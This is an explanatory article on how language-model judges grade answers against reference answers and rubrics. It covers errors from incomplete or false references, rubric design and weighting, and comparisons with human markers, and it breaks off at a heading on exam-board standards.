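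Some evidence suggests that low scores are less trustworthy than high ones. Roychowdhury and colleagues had telecom experts judge answers from three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B. Depending on the version, answers that the formula scored above 0.7 were correct 87% to 96% of the time, while those it scored below 0.3 were wrong only 72% to 79% of the time. Penalties for true additions could explain part of this gap, but the model that sorted the statements also made mistakes, and the results don't separate the two causes.

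### Right answers that five judges rejected

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* shows how a reference affects the marking of right and wrong answers when a judge marks directly, without a formula. Its main experiment used 1,151 school and textbook questions, most worth one or two marks, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Three people marked every answer, and their majority verdict was the standard for comparison. Five leading models from late 2025 then marked the answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having a model corrupt the correct ones, for example by moving a decimal point, flipping a sign or doubling the main number.

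The table gives each judge's average error as a fraction of the available marks. The equivalent figure for the human markers was 0.051.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
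| Average mark of the five | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Seeing the correct solution helped every judge, but almost entirely in marking wrong answers. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the error of the five judges' average mark was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. Without the solution, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and this fell to 2 with the solution. The number of answers that all five judges gave zero but people had given full marks rose from 9 to 12.

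The judges rejected some right answers, including one that gave the difference between two sports fields as 9.361 yards when the textbook had rounded it to 9.4. Others were rough estimates within a reasonable range, or sound explanations in unexpected words. Providing a correct solution doesn't prevent such rejections if the judge can't determine how much variation to allow. The study suggests that a solution may even lead the judge to accept a narrower range of answers, although a rise from 9 to 12 is too small to establish this.

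False solutions caused much larger grading errors, with the judges' average error on fully correct answers rising to between 29% and 60% of the marks. Many of these answers got close to zero, and on five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave a fully correct answer no marks. GPT-4o had often disregarded false references in the swapped-reference experiment, but these newer judges mostly followed them.

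The false solution affected the judges' ranking of the answers less than their marks. The rank correlation between the judges' average mark and the human marks was 0.849 without a solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with the false one. A single bad reference could therefore cause a student to fail, even though a developer comparing two chatbots might never notice a few of them.

The same study got very different results for essays. Five people marked 55 scripts, each containing five physics essays of about 300 words, on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. The language models marked the same scripts without a reference essay. In one condition, they were given the human markers' guidance, which listed course content and ideas that an essay might include. The guidance barely changed the models' average mark, which rose from 52.4 to 53.6 out of 100, while the human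 average was 66.3. It reduced GPT-5.2's average error from 11.0 to 8.7 marks but increased Grok 4.1's from 9.6 to 14.5.

When the prompt also included five scripts with their human marks, the judges' average rose to 64.0, and the error of their combined mark fell from 12.9 to 3.2. The judges seem to have learned where marks usually fall, but they were no better at telling good essays from bad ones. The rank correlation between their combined mark and the human average was 0.09 without guidance, −0.04 with it and 0.03 with the marked scripts added.

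The human marks were too inconsistent to show whether guidance makes a judge penalize good work that goes beyond it. The ICC for a single marker was only 0.035, which gives the average of five markers a reliability of about 0.15. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every essay would be expected to correlate with that average at only about 0.4, the square root of its reliability.

### Correct answers that the references omit

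To find out how often reference-based grading rejects correct answers, people have to check the facts without looking at the references. Feng, Zhang and Chen did this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) for short factual questions, each with a list of acceptable answers. In their main test, annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers marked wrong by the dataset's reference-based labels were factually correct. Only about 4% of those marked right were incorrect. A mismatch with the references was therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a match was of a right one.

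Gaps in the references also lowered the scores that model judges gave. On 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that annotators accepted, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that also received facts from a search gave average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

Feng and colleagues then built a grader, FactForm, that trusts a match and investigates a mismatch. A model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches based only on the question and condenses the results into a short note. Because the search doesn't use the answer, a confident but false answer can't steer it toward supporting passages. The judge then fills in a form, and a program converts its choices into a score:

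- An answer that matches a reference gets 1.
- For any other answer, the note decides, with 1 if it supports the answer and 0 if it contradicts it.
- If the note doesn't settle an answer that differs from the references, the judge uses its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure or 0 for incorrect.
- If the note doesn't settle an answer that is less specific than a reference but compatible with it, the answer gets 0.85.
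- A false statement about the thing asked cuts any of these scores to a quarter.

The form supplies 90% of the final score. The rest is the judge's overall estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

The next table compares FactForm with three judges that were given only the references. All four used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to grade 384 new answers with human labels.

| Grader | Average loss on correct answers | Average score of wrong answers | Mean of the two |
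|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Right or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm roughly halved the marks that correct answers lost, but it also gave wrong answers higher marks than the right-or-wrong judge did. Its advantage came entirely from answers that the dataset had labeled wrong. On those labeled right, the right-or-wrong judge had a smaller average error, 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Plain comparison with the reference is hard to improve on when the references are complete and current. It is also cheaper, at about $0.0008 per answer against $0.0034 for two FactForm runs.

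### Why adding more judges doesn't help

Averaging scores from several judges, like averaging repeated runs of one judge, can't remove an error they all share. As an example, Feng and colleagues cite the low scores that judges given only the references assign to correct answers the references omit. Using models from different companies doesn't help if the fault is in the reference they share. In the physics experiment, models from five companies all scored a correct answer zero, so their average was also zero.

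Disagreement between judges is also a poor warning of this problem, because an answer that gets zero from every judge shows no disagreement. Disagreement was a good guide to error overall on the physics questions marked without a solution, where having a person correctly re-mark the 20% of answers with the most disagreement would have removed 59% of the total error. It was a weaker guide on longer university exam questions, where its rank correlation with error was 0.40 instead of 0.85. For the essays, the correlation was −0.28.

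### When the reference itself is wrong

References can be wrong even when leading experts write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. It compared numerical answers instead of using a model judge, partly to avoid errors in matching different forms of the same expression. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

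In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger check. Every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong on 250 questions across four physics benchmarks, and physicists looked for the cause.

| Benchmark | Grader | Flawed question or reference | Grader's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Model judge | 86 | 4 | 8 |
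| UGPhysics | Rules and a model judge | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | Rules | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 26 | 48 | 0 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures were the model's own errors. The two rule-based graders caused most of the failures on their benchmarks, often by rejecting a correct answer written in a different form from the reference. One gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference was the equivalent √6P/18. Model judges seem to handle differences in form well, since graders that used one caused only 7 of 120 failures. But they couldn't correct for flawed material, which caused 104 of the 120.

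Some of these flaws were questions that left out an assumption the answer depended on, rather than wrong references. One problem in another benchmark, CritPt, asked for an energy but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four. A grader whose reference contains only one of these results would fail a solver who reasonably chose the other convention.

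The clearest evidence that faulty questions and reference answers can distort scores comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics. After experts repaired 29 questions or references and dropped one question, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same judge and instructions. Models also make such errors when they write references, as Krumdick and colleagues found with GPT-4's reference answers for MT-Bench.

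If evaluators check only a strong model's answers that were marked wrong, they find references that reject right answers but miss those that accept wrong ones, so their corrections can only raise the model's score. In their main test, Feng and colleagues avoided this bias by labeling every answer on which the graders disagreed and a random sample of the rest. Evaluators who audit references should also check some answers that were marked correct.

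### What this means for long answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short answers. Feng and colleagues tested brief factual replies and state that long answers remain untested. The physics benchmarks mostly have a single final result. The closest evidence on longer text comes from Kumar and colleagues, who found that giving the judge a correct human summary made it flag many more of the sound sentences in other summaries. Those texts were still much shorter than a report. The LongJudgeBench results on research reports don't show whether judges deducted marks for true additions.

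The formula suggests that the problem gets worse as reports get longer. If a reference has 20 facts and a report contains all of them plus 40 other true ones, the report scores 20 / (20 + 0.5 × 40), or 0.50. With 100 other true facts, it scores 0.29. A judge that gives one overall score doesn't calculate anything like this, so it may penalize the extra facts far less, but an evaluator can't assume that it does.

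An evaluator can directly test how a judge grades material that isn't in the reference. The evaluator takes several long answers that experts consider complete and makes three longer versions of each, by adding a paragraph that is true and useful, one that is true but irrelevant, or one that is relevant but false. The judge then grades all the versions several times with the same reference. A lower score for the version with the useful paragraph means the judge is penalizing good answers, and if the false paragraph doesn't lower the score, the judge is ignoring everything outside the reference.

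### Additions that deserve a penalty

A judge shouldn't excuse every addition. Ispas and colleagues imagine asking which country Einstein was born in and getting an answer that also gives Germany's population, which is correct but wasn't asked for. They prefer recall when the user wants particular information and doesn't mind extra detail, and the stricter formula when answers should match an expected structure. They used recall, partly because the people who labeled their data hadn't considered the extra information.

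Additions can also be a hedge. A student who can't remember whether Crick or James Watson named the central dogma could mention both, and recall would give full credit for the right name. FactForm gives an answer that offers several candidates only 0.25. A student who writes down everything they know about DNA similarly leaves the marker to find the relevant parts. Some penalty for length also seems fair when the question sets a word limit or asks for a brief reply.

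The real fault of the formula is that it charges the same price for a useful fact, an irrelevant one and a false one. The scoring system for the 2025 LiveRAG competition, described by Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, separates usefulness from irrelevance. A judge classifies each claim in the answer and the reference as direct, useful or useless for answering the question. It then calculates two measures. Coverage is how much of the important content of the reference appears in the answer, with deductions for contradictions. Relatedness looks only at the answer:

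relatedness = direct claims / (direct claims + useless claims)

The correctness score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, 2 × coverage × relatedness / (coverage + relatedness). Suppose the judge classifies the four facts about the central dogma as direct. If the six additions are all useful, they don't affect either measure, and the score is 1.00. If they are all useless, relatedness is 4/10 and the score is 0.57, the same as under the RAGAS formula. If three are useful and three are useless, the score is 0.73.

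This seems a fairer way to treat additions, but a relevant addition can still be false. A false claim about ribosomes could easily count as useful, and it would lose no points if the reference didn't mention ribosomes. LiveRAG therefore needed a separate check on whether each claim had support.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy for incomplete references is to write more of them. This should help most when there are a few known methods, such as two standard proofs of a theorem. The scores depend on how the evaluator combines the references. Suppose a second reference on the central dogma has the original four facts and three of the six additions. If the evaluator merges the references into one list of seven facts, a concise answer with the original four scores only 4 / (4 + 0.5 × 3), or 0.73. Grading against each reference separately and keeping the higher score gives the concise answer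 1.00 and the long one 0.82. But more references won't cover everything. The questions used by Feng and colleagues already had lists of acceptable answers that still left out many correct ones.

Checking additions against sources can cover facts that the reference omits. FactForm's results are good evidence of this for short answers. Giving FactForm's notes to ordinary judges also reduced their average error by 0.017 to 0.019. However, the check depends on the quality of its sources, and FactForm sometimes accepted a wrong answer because a note was loosely worded.

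LiveRAG checked each claim against the passages that the competing system had retrieved. A claim scored 1 if a passage supported it, 0 if none did and −1 if the passages contradicted it, and the system's faithfulness score was the average. This catches many false additions, but a true fact from outside the passages still gets 0 and lowers the average, so systems are penalized for going beyond their sources instead of beyond the reference. That is reasonable for a system that is supposed to use only certain documents. For a student's answer or a research report, it would be better to mark such claims as unverified and have a person check the important ones. A long report could contain dozens of them, so this would take much more work than for a one-line answer.

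A remedy that takes less work is to tell the judge what to accept. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about a fictional company's documents, uses two kinds of judgment. One judge decides whether the answer is broadly correct, allowing extra context and detail but not factual conflicts with the reference or mismatched quantities. Separate calls to a judge each check whether the answer contains one required fact. A broadly correct answer scores the share of required facts it contains, and any other answer scores zero.

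Under this rule, the long answer about the central dogma scores 1.00, and the one that omits Crick scores 0.75 if the judge considers it broadly correct. Correct additions no longer lower the score, but false ones don't either unless they conflict with the reference. Sun and colleagues partly address this by having some references explicitly rule out specific likely errors. They don't compare the grades with those from a judge without the lenient instruction, so it is unclear how much the wording helps.

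The physics experiment suggests that telling judges to credit other methods isn't enough. Its prompt told them to do so if the method was clearly correct, but also to be strict about what earned credit. Given this prompt and a correct solution, all five judges still gave zero to 12 correct answers. More specific instructions might work better, such as how much rounding to allow, what range is acceptable for an estimate, and which conventions are equivalent.

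None of these remedies lets an answer score higher than the reference. If the reference represents full marks, a judge can't reward an answer for being more accurate or more useful. An evaluator could tell the judge that the reference deserves 7 out of 10 and keep 8 to 10 for answers that improve on it. But Li, Dou and colleagues found that when a reference had less than full marks, the scores of other answers moved toward the reference's score, so many good answers might end up at 7. It might be safer to ask the judge whether the answer is worse than the reference, equally good or better, and to run the comparison in both orders. None of the studies described here tests either approach, so an evaluator would have to check the results against expert grades.

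When a reference is wrong, the remedy is to correct it. Sun and colleagues allow the references in EnterpriseRAG-Bench to be revised, because no one could check every question against 500,000 documents. When a system finds documents that the reference didn't use, three judges vote on which documents are necessary. An original document stays unless most of the judges call it unhelpful, and a new one needs a clear majority to be added. If the set changes, a model rewrites the reference answer and its list of facts.

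This puts the burden of proof on changing the reference, which makes sense when most references are right. But three judges can share a mistaken belief, just as five physics judges all wrongly gave a zero. For an exam, or any test with few questions, an expert should approve each correction, as the physicists did in TheoPhysEval. When a strong model disagrees with a reference, that is reason to recheck the reference but doesn't prove it wrong.

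Correcting a reference, like adding an example partway through a project, also means regrading every earlier answer to that question. Sun and colleagues avoid this on their public leaderboard by scoring all systems against the original references and saving corrections for the next version. This keeps the comparison consistent, but until then some systems will lose marks for right answers, which would be hard to justify if the answers came from students.

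## Writing a rubric in place of a single model answer

A rubric lists what any answer must do to earn full marks, whereas a reference answer shows one way to earn them. Two answers that use different methods or facts can therefore both score well under a rubric. Including extra true information doesn't lower the score unless a criterion penalizes it.

### From one grade to a list of verdicts

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, wrote rubrics for 101 research tasks, with 20 to 43 criteria each. Every criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something an adequate report must contain, smaller positive weights mark desirable extras, and negative weights mark faults. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the score is

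score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria / sum of the positive weights

In the simplest version, the verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. On a negative criterion, yes means the answer has the fault.

Here is a short rubric of this kind for the question about the central dogma of molecular biology. The verdicts are for an answer that covers everything the question asks, adds nothing else and repeats itself once.

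| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that information passes from DNA to RNA to protein | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that transcription makes RNA from DNA | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains that translation makes protein from RNA | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Credits Francis Crick with the name | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Adds a correct, useful detail, such as the role of ribosomes | +2 | No | 0 |
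| Makes a false statement about molecular biology | −4 | No | 0 |
| Repeats a point in different words | −1 | Yes | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 20, so the score is 17/20, or 0.85. If the judge found the account of translation too thin on another run and changed that verdict to no, the score would drop to 12/20, or 0.60. Changing the verdict on Crick instead would lower it to 0.70.

Each verdict has less effect on the score when the rubric is longer. With 26 positive criteria averaging 3 points each, a changed verdict on a 5-point criterion would move the score by 5/78, or about 0.06. The forum post *Making LLM Graders Consistent* recommends a dozen or two preset criteria for this reason, and points out that even fairly arbitrary criteria will make the average more stable. But a longer rubric also reduces the penalty for a serious failure. On the 26-criterion rubric, an answer that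 got translation wrong and met every other criterion would still score 0.94.

*ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a weighted sum also assumes that the criteria contribute independently. The criteria in the short rubric are not independent. An answer that says translation makes RNA fails the translation criterion and also triggers the −4 criterion for false statements, so it loses 9 points out of 20 for one mistake. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) advises rubric writers never to punish the same error more than once. The writer of this rubric could limit the −4 criterion to errors that no other criterion covers.

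Some errors should result in a poor grade, whatever else the answer gets right. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal exams, Nagl (2026) recommends defining these errors in advance and penalizing them with either minus points or a final grade below the computed one. Nagl also recommends having a program add up the points, because models sometimes add them up wrongly.

### Yes or no, or something in between

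Sharma and colleagues tested whether judges should be able to give half credit. Nine people and three model judges graded 303 reports written by three commercial research systems, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers measured the models' agreement with the human verdicts using macro F1, which averages how accurately a judge identifies the cases for each verdict. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with all three verdicts, and 0.72 to 0.76 when "partially satisfied" was counted as "not satisfied".

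Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. Some of the improvement is automatic, though, because merging two categories removes every disagreement between them, even if the judge grades no better. Random guessing among equally common verdicts would also score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two.

The change lowered all three systems' scores but left their order the same:

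| System | Three levels | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Yes-or-no verdicts therefore do little harm when a developer is comparing systems, but a student who half meets a 5-point criterion loses a good deal of credit. If answers often seem to deserve half credit on a criterion, its author can usually split it in two, as in the short rubric, which separates transcription from translation.

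The wording of the criteria mattered too. Adding a few brief examples to each criterion raised agreement on yes-or-no verdicts by 1 to 3 points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

### One call or many

A judge can read the whole rubric at once or consider each criterion in a separate call. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five methods on four sets of expert-graded work:

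- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the full rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required item in its own call, and a program counts the passes.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into smaller criteria, and software sets their weights using artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
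- **Prompt optimization:** software searches for the prompt that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

The table gives the average error as a fraction of the scale for two of the five judges. The "split" column refers to the list of items for biology answers and DNA orders, and to criteria decomposition for the other two tasks.

| Task | Judge | Single rubric | Split | Metaprompting | Prompt optimization |
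|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| School essays | GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
| Replies to harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Replies to harmful requests | GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |
| Biology answers | GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Biology answers | GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
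| DNA orders by AI agents | GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| DNA orders by AI agents | GPT-4o mini | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.214 | 0.198 |

The single rubric usually did best, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. On the essays, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric had a smaller error than three non-expert human graders (0.134 against 0.159). The main exception was the biology answers, where small models did better when given one rubric item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error there fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Some of these questions had 22 items to check, which may have been too many for a small model in one call.

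These results are weak evidence against separate criteria in general. The experts gave each essay one overall score from 1 to 6, using the same descriptions that the single-rubric judge received. The decomposed version had to reproduce that overall score from criteria that a model had written. Dev and colleagues didn't test criteria that experts had written for each essay task. The models they used as judges are also old by late 2026.

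Evidence from law exams gives another reason to use one call. Nagl describes a study of four US law-school finals in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without the professor's rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with it. Asking GPT-5 to score each element of the rubric added nothing. However, with one call, a single overall impression may influence every verdict, a known problem with human raters' sub-scores.

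Adding more criteria doesn't reliably help either. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five model judges and pairs of experts grade 45 research reports. The judges' average correlation with the experts was 0.64 when they gave one overall score, 0.67 when they scored a few broad dimensions, and 0.62 when they used 101 detailed criteria that were the same for every report. These three figures are too close to rank, since the judges differed from each other by more than that. When experts added guidance on what each report should contain, the correlation rose to 0.75, not far below the 0.81 between the experts. The judges also agreed with each other most with this guidance, which gave them knowledge of the task that the detailed general criteria didn't supply.

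### When the choice of judge hardly matters

A cheap judge may be as reliable as an expensive one if the scoring standard is good enough. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two mid-priced models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers.

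Replacing the two most expensive of these judges with the two cheapest changed an answer's score by an average of 1.9% of full marks. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also gave nearly the same scores. The judges were close to interchangeable on this exam, although the 95.6% partly reflects the mix of questions, because the calculation pools easier and harder ones.

Lin uses "rubric" for the whole scoring standard, including the official answer where the exam board published one. To find out which part mattered, Lin had the judges regrade 12 questions with less and less guidance. The judges' ICC was 0.880 with the official answer and the criteria, 0.888 with the official answer alone, and 0.628 with neither. With neither, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks.

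Without a reference, a judge depends on its own knowledge, as Krumdick and colleagues found with finance questions. The judges still told good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the writers' scores shrank to about a third of its original size. More reasoning effort also brought judges closer to the original scores when they had no reference, although it had made almost no difference when they had one.

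Lin concludes that nearly all the benefit comes from the official answer, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. No judge received the criteria without the official answer, so criteria alone might have worked as well. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and on these, whatever guidance the judges had, they gave all six writers nearly the same mark. The finding that criteria added nothing rests mainly on five questions whose answers clearly differed in quality. No human examiner graded the answers, so the study shows that the judges agreed but not whether their grades were right.

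For longer work, criteria seem to help more than reference answers. A marking scheme improved the grading of mathematical proofs more than a reference solution did, and a rubric helped more than a reference with the plain-text research reports in LongJudgeBench. Nagl reports that on German law exams, the grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, and the two together helped most. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders. It is sensible to start by giving the judge official answers for matters of fact and criteria for everything that earns partial credit, then check that both help.

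### Agreement without insight

Judges may agree because their rubrics share a structure, even if they don't understand the answer. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score pieces of writing by two models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.24. When the judges still wrote their own criteria but organized them under five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to 0.62.

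Song and colleagues attribute 62% of total agreement to this shared structure. They appear to have calculated the figure by dividing the increase of 0.38 by the final value of 0.62. They argue that much of the agreement reported between model judges comes from this structure rather than a shared understanding of quality.

Some of the increase in agreement has a more innocent explanation. Two excellent judges should disagree if one grades mostly for style and the other mostly for accuracy, and shared headings make their criteria more similar. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they can't show which set of grades was more accurate.

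In a more troubling example from their study, a model wrote an investment pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10, praising its formatting and confident projections, but they all missed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When each judge first had to set out what it knew about the subject and then write a rubric, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. An expert who knew about the ban could have used a single criterion to tell all three judges to check whether the pitch addressed it.

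*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the verdicts of three language models and two "decision models" with human verdicts. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The five models graded 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine datasets. Seven of the datasets used graded levels rather than yes or no, and on all seven the models agreed with each other more than with people. On essays by English learners, for example, in the group that included the decision model Jev, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and people.

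The judges often made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The pattern held when the language models read the whole rubric at once, reasoned for longer or came from a more expensive tier.

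Because the judges shared so many errors, combining their verdicts never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried keeping a decision model's confident verdicts and sending the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models, this gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. It did save money, often more than half the cost of the best language model.

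Some of these errors are debatable. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed. The judges also used criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had worded, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions, so some of the gap may come from conventions that the raters knew but the rubric left out. If so, adding those conventions to the rubric would help more than adding another judge.

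### What a list of criteria can miss

A judge that follows a rubric strictly ignores everything outside it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to grade only the criteria it receives and not to add its own. This makes grades easier to predict and explain, but the judge won't reward an insight or penalize an error that the criteria don't cover.

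In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge model scored answers to a public procurement law exam far higher than the exam committee did, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Narrow criteria can also miss the quality of the whole answer. A report might include all the required facts and still fail to build an argument from them. Nagl cites JudgmentBench, in which lawyers graded legal answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers' judgments had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.38 and 0.20, respectively.

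This result probably exaggerates the weakness of rubrics. The researchers created the three levels through prompting, so every aspect of an answer improved or worsened together, which makes the overall impression unusually informative. Nobody had first checked the rubrics against graded answers. Still, the result suggests that evaluators could test a rubric by asking experts to compare some pairs of answers without it, then looking closely at any pair that the rubric ranks in the opposite order. The experts' reasons may reveal a missing criterion.

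### Who writes the criteria, and how to test them

Someone who knows the subject and is accountable for the grades should write or approve the criteria. For exams, Nagl gives this responsibility to the examiner. A model can write a first draft, but it should mark which criteria come from the question or the official solution and which are its own suggestions. Sharma and colleagues used no model-written criteria. One person drafted each rubric, another reviewed it until the two agreed, and a third made a final check. All three had scientific or technical backgrounds and chose fields they knew, though they weren't specialists in every topic.

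Writing a rubric takes time. ResearchRubrics needed more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per task. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark that needed about three expert hours for each question and its rubric. This much work is easier to justify for an exam question that hundreds of students will answer than for a question that a single user will ask once.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, identify nine ways a rubric can fail, including vague wording, missing or duplicate criteria, and criteria that an answer can satisfy without doing the task well. One of their tests asks each member of a panel whether a criterion is essential. If n of N members say yes, the content validity ratio is

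content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If four of five experts call the translation criterion essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. If only two do, the ratio is −0.2, and the author should reconsider whether to include the criterion.

The votes can also test the weights. Of 48 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues could check this way, 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. They also calculated that an answer failing only the essential criterion with the smallest weight would keep 95% of the score on average. These figures are provisional because the panel consisted of GPT-5.5 playing five expert roles, but human experts could vote in the same way.

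Asking a model directly to identify a rubric's fault is less promising. When Aich and colleagues planted one fault each in many rubrics and mixed in some sound ones, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound.

A simple way to test a criterion is to take an answer that meets it and edit a copy to fail only that criterion. The judge should change its verdict on that criterion and no other. If that verdict doesn't change, the criterion's wording may be too loose. If several verdicts change, the criteria probably overlap.

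To find missing criteria, *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write an answer designed to satisfy the whole rubric and an expert reviewer list what the answer still lacks. An omission becomes a new criterion only if an expert would call any answer incomplete without it, whatever method the answer used. Without this condition, the rubric would gradually turn back into a single reference answer.

### Crediting merit nobody foresaw

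Some alternative answers are predictable. If a question has two defensible conclusions, the criteria can reward the quality of the argument instead of the conclusion. If a different method skips steps, it needs its own set of criteria. Nagl gives the example of a law exam with 4 points for question A and 6 for question B, where one defensible answer to A means that B never arises. Marking a student who gives that answer out of 10 caps the score at 4, but marking out of 4 could give full marks for much less work. The examiner has to decide in advance how to make the two routes comparable.

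The rubric can reserve a small share of the points for strengths that nobody predicted. Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth and letting the grader award these points only with a written reason. In the 20-point rubric for the central dogma, 2 points could go to an answer that explains why information doesn't pass from protein back to DNA. The limit stops a vague impression of brilliance from outweighing the stated criteria, and the written reason lets someone else check the award.

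Two points won't make up for all the steps missing from an answer that takes an entirely different route. The judge should flag such an answer for an expert instead of marking every missing step as a failure. It isn't clear how reliably judges would notice these cases, since Nagl found no study that had tested a grader of legal answers on defensible alternative solutions. An evaluator could test this by including a few unusual but correct answers in a trial run.

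If the expert accepts the new route, it belongs in the next version of the rubric. The evaluator then has to regrade earlier answers, as they would after correcting a reference answer.

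## How human raters are calibrated, and how model judges compare

Two people can apply the same rubric and still disagree about how full an explanation has to be to earn its points. Exam boards have too many scripts for one person to mark. In the summer of 2025, students in England produced more than 17 million scripts for GCSEs, AS and A levels, the main school exams at ages 16 to 18. Marking them took around 73,000 examiner contracts, according to Ofqual, the exams regulator. To limit such disagreement, the boards train examiners to a shared standard before marking starts and keep checking them until it ends.

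### How a board sets its standard

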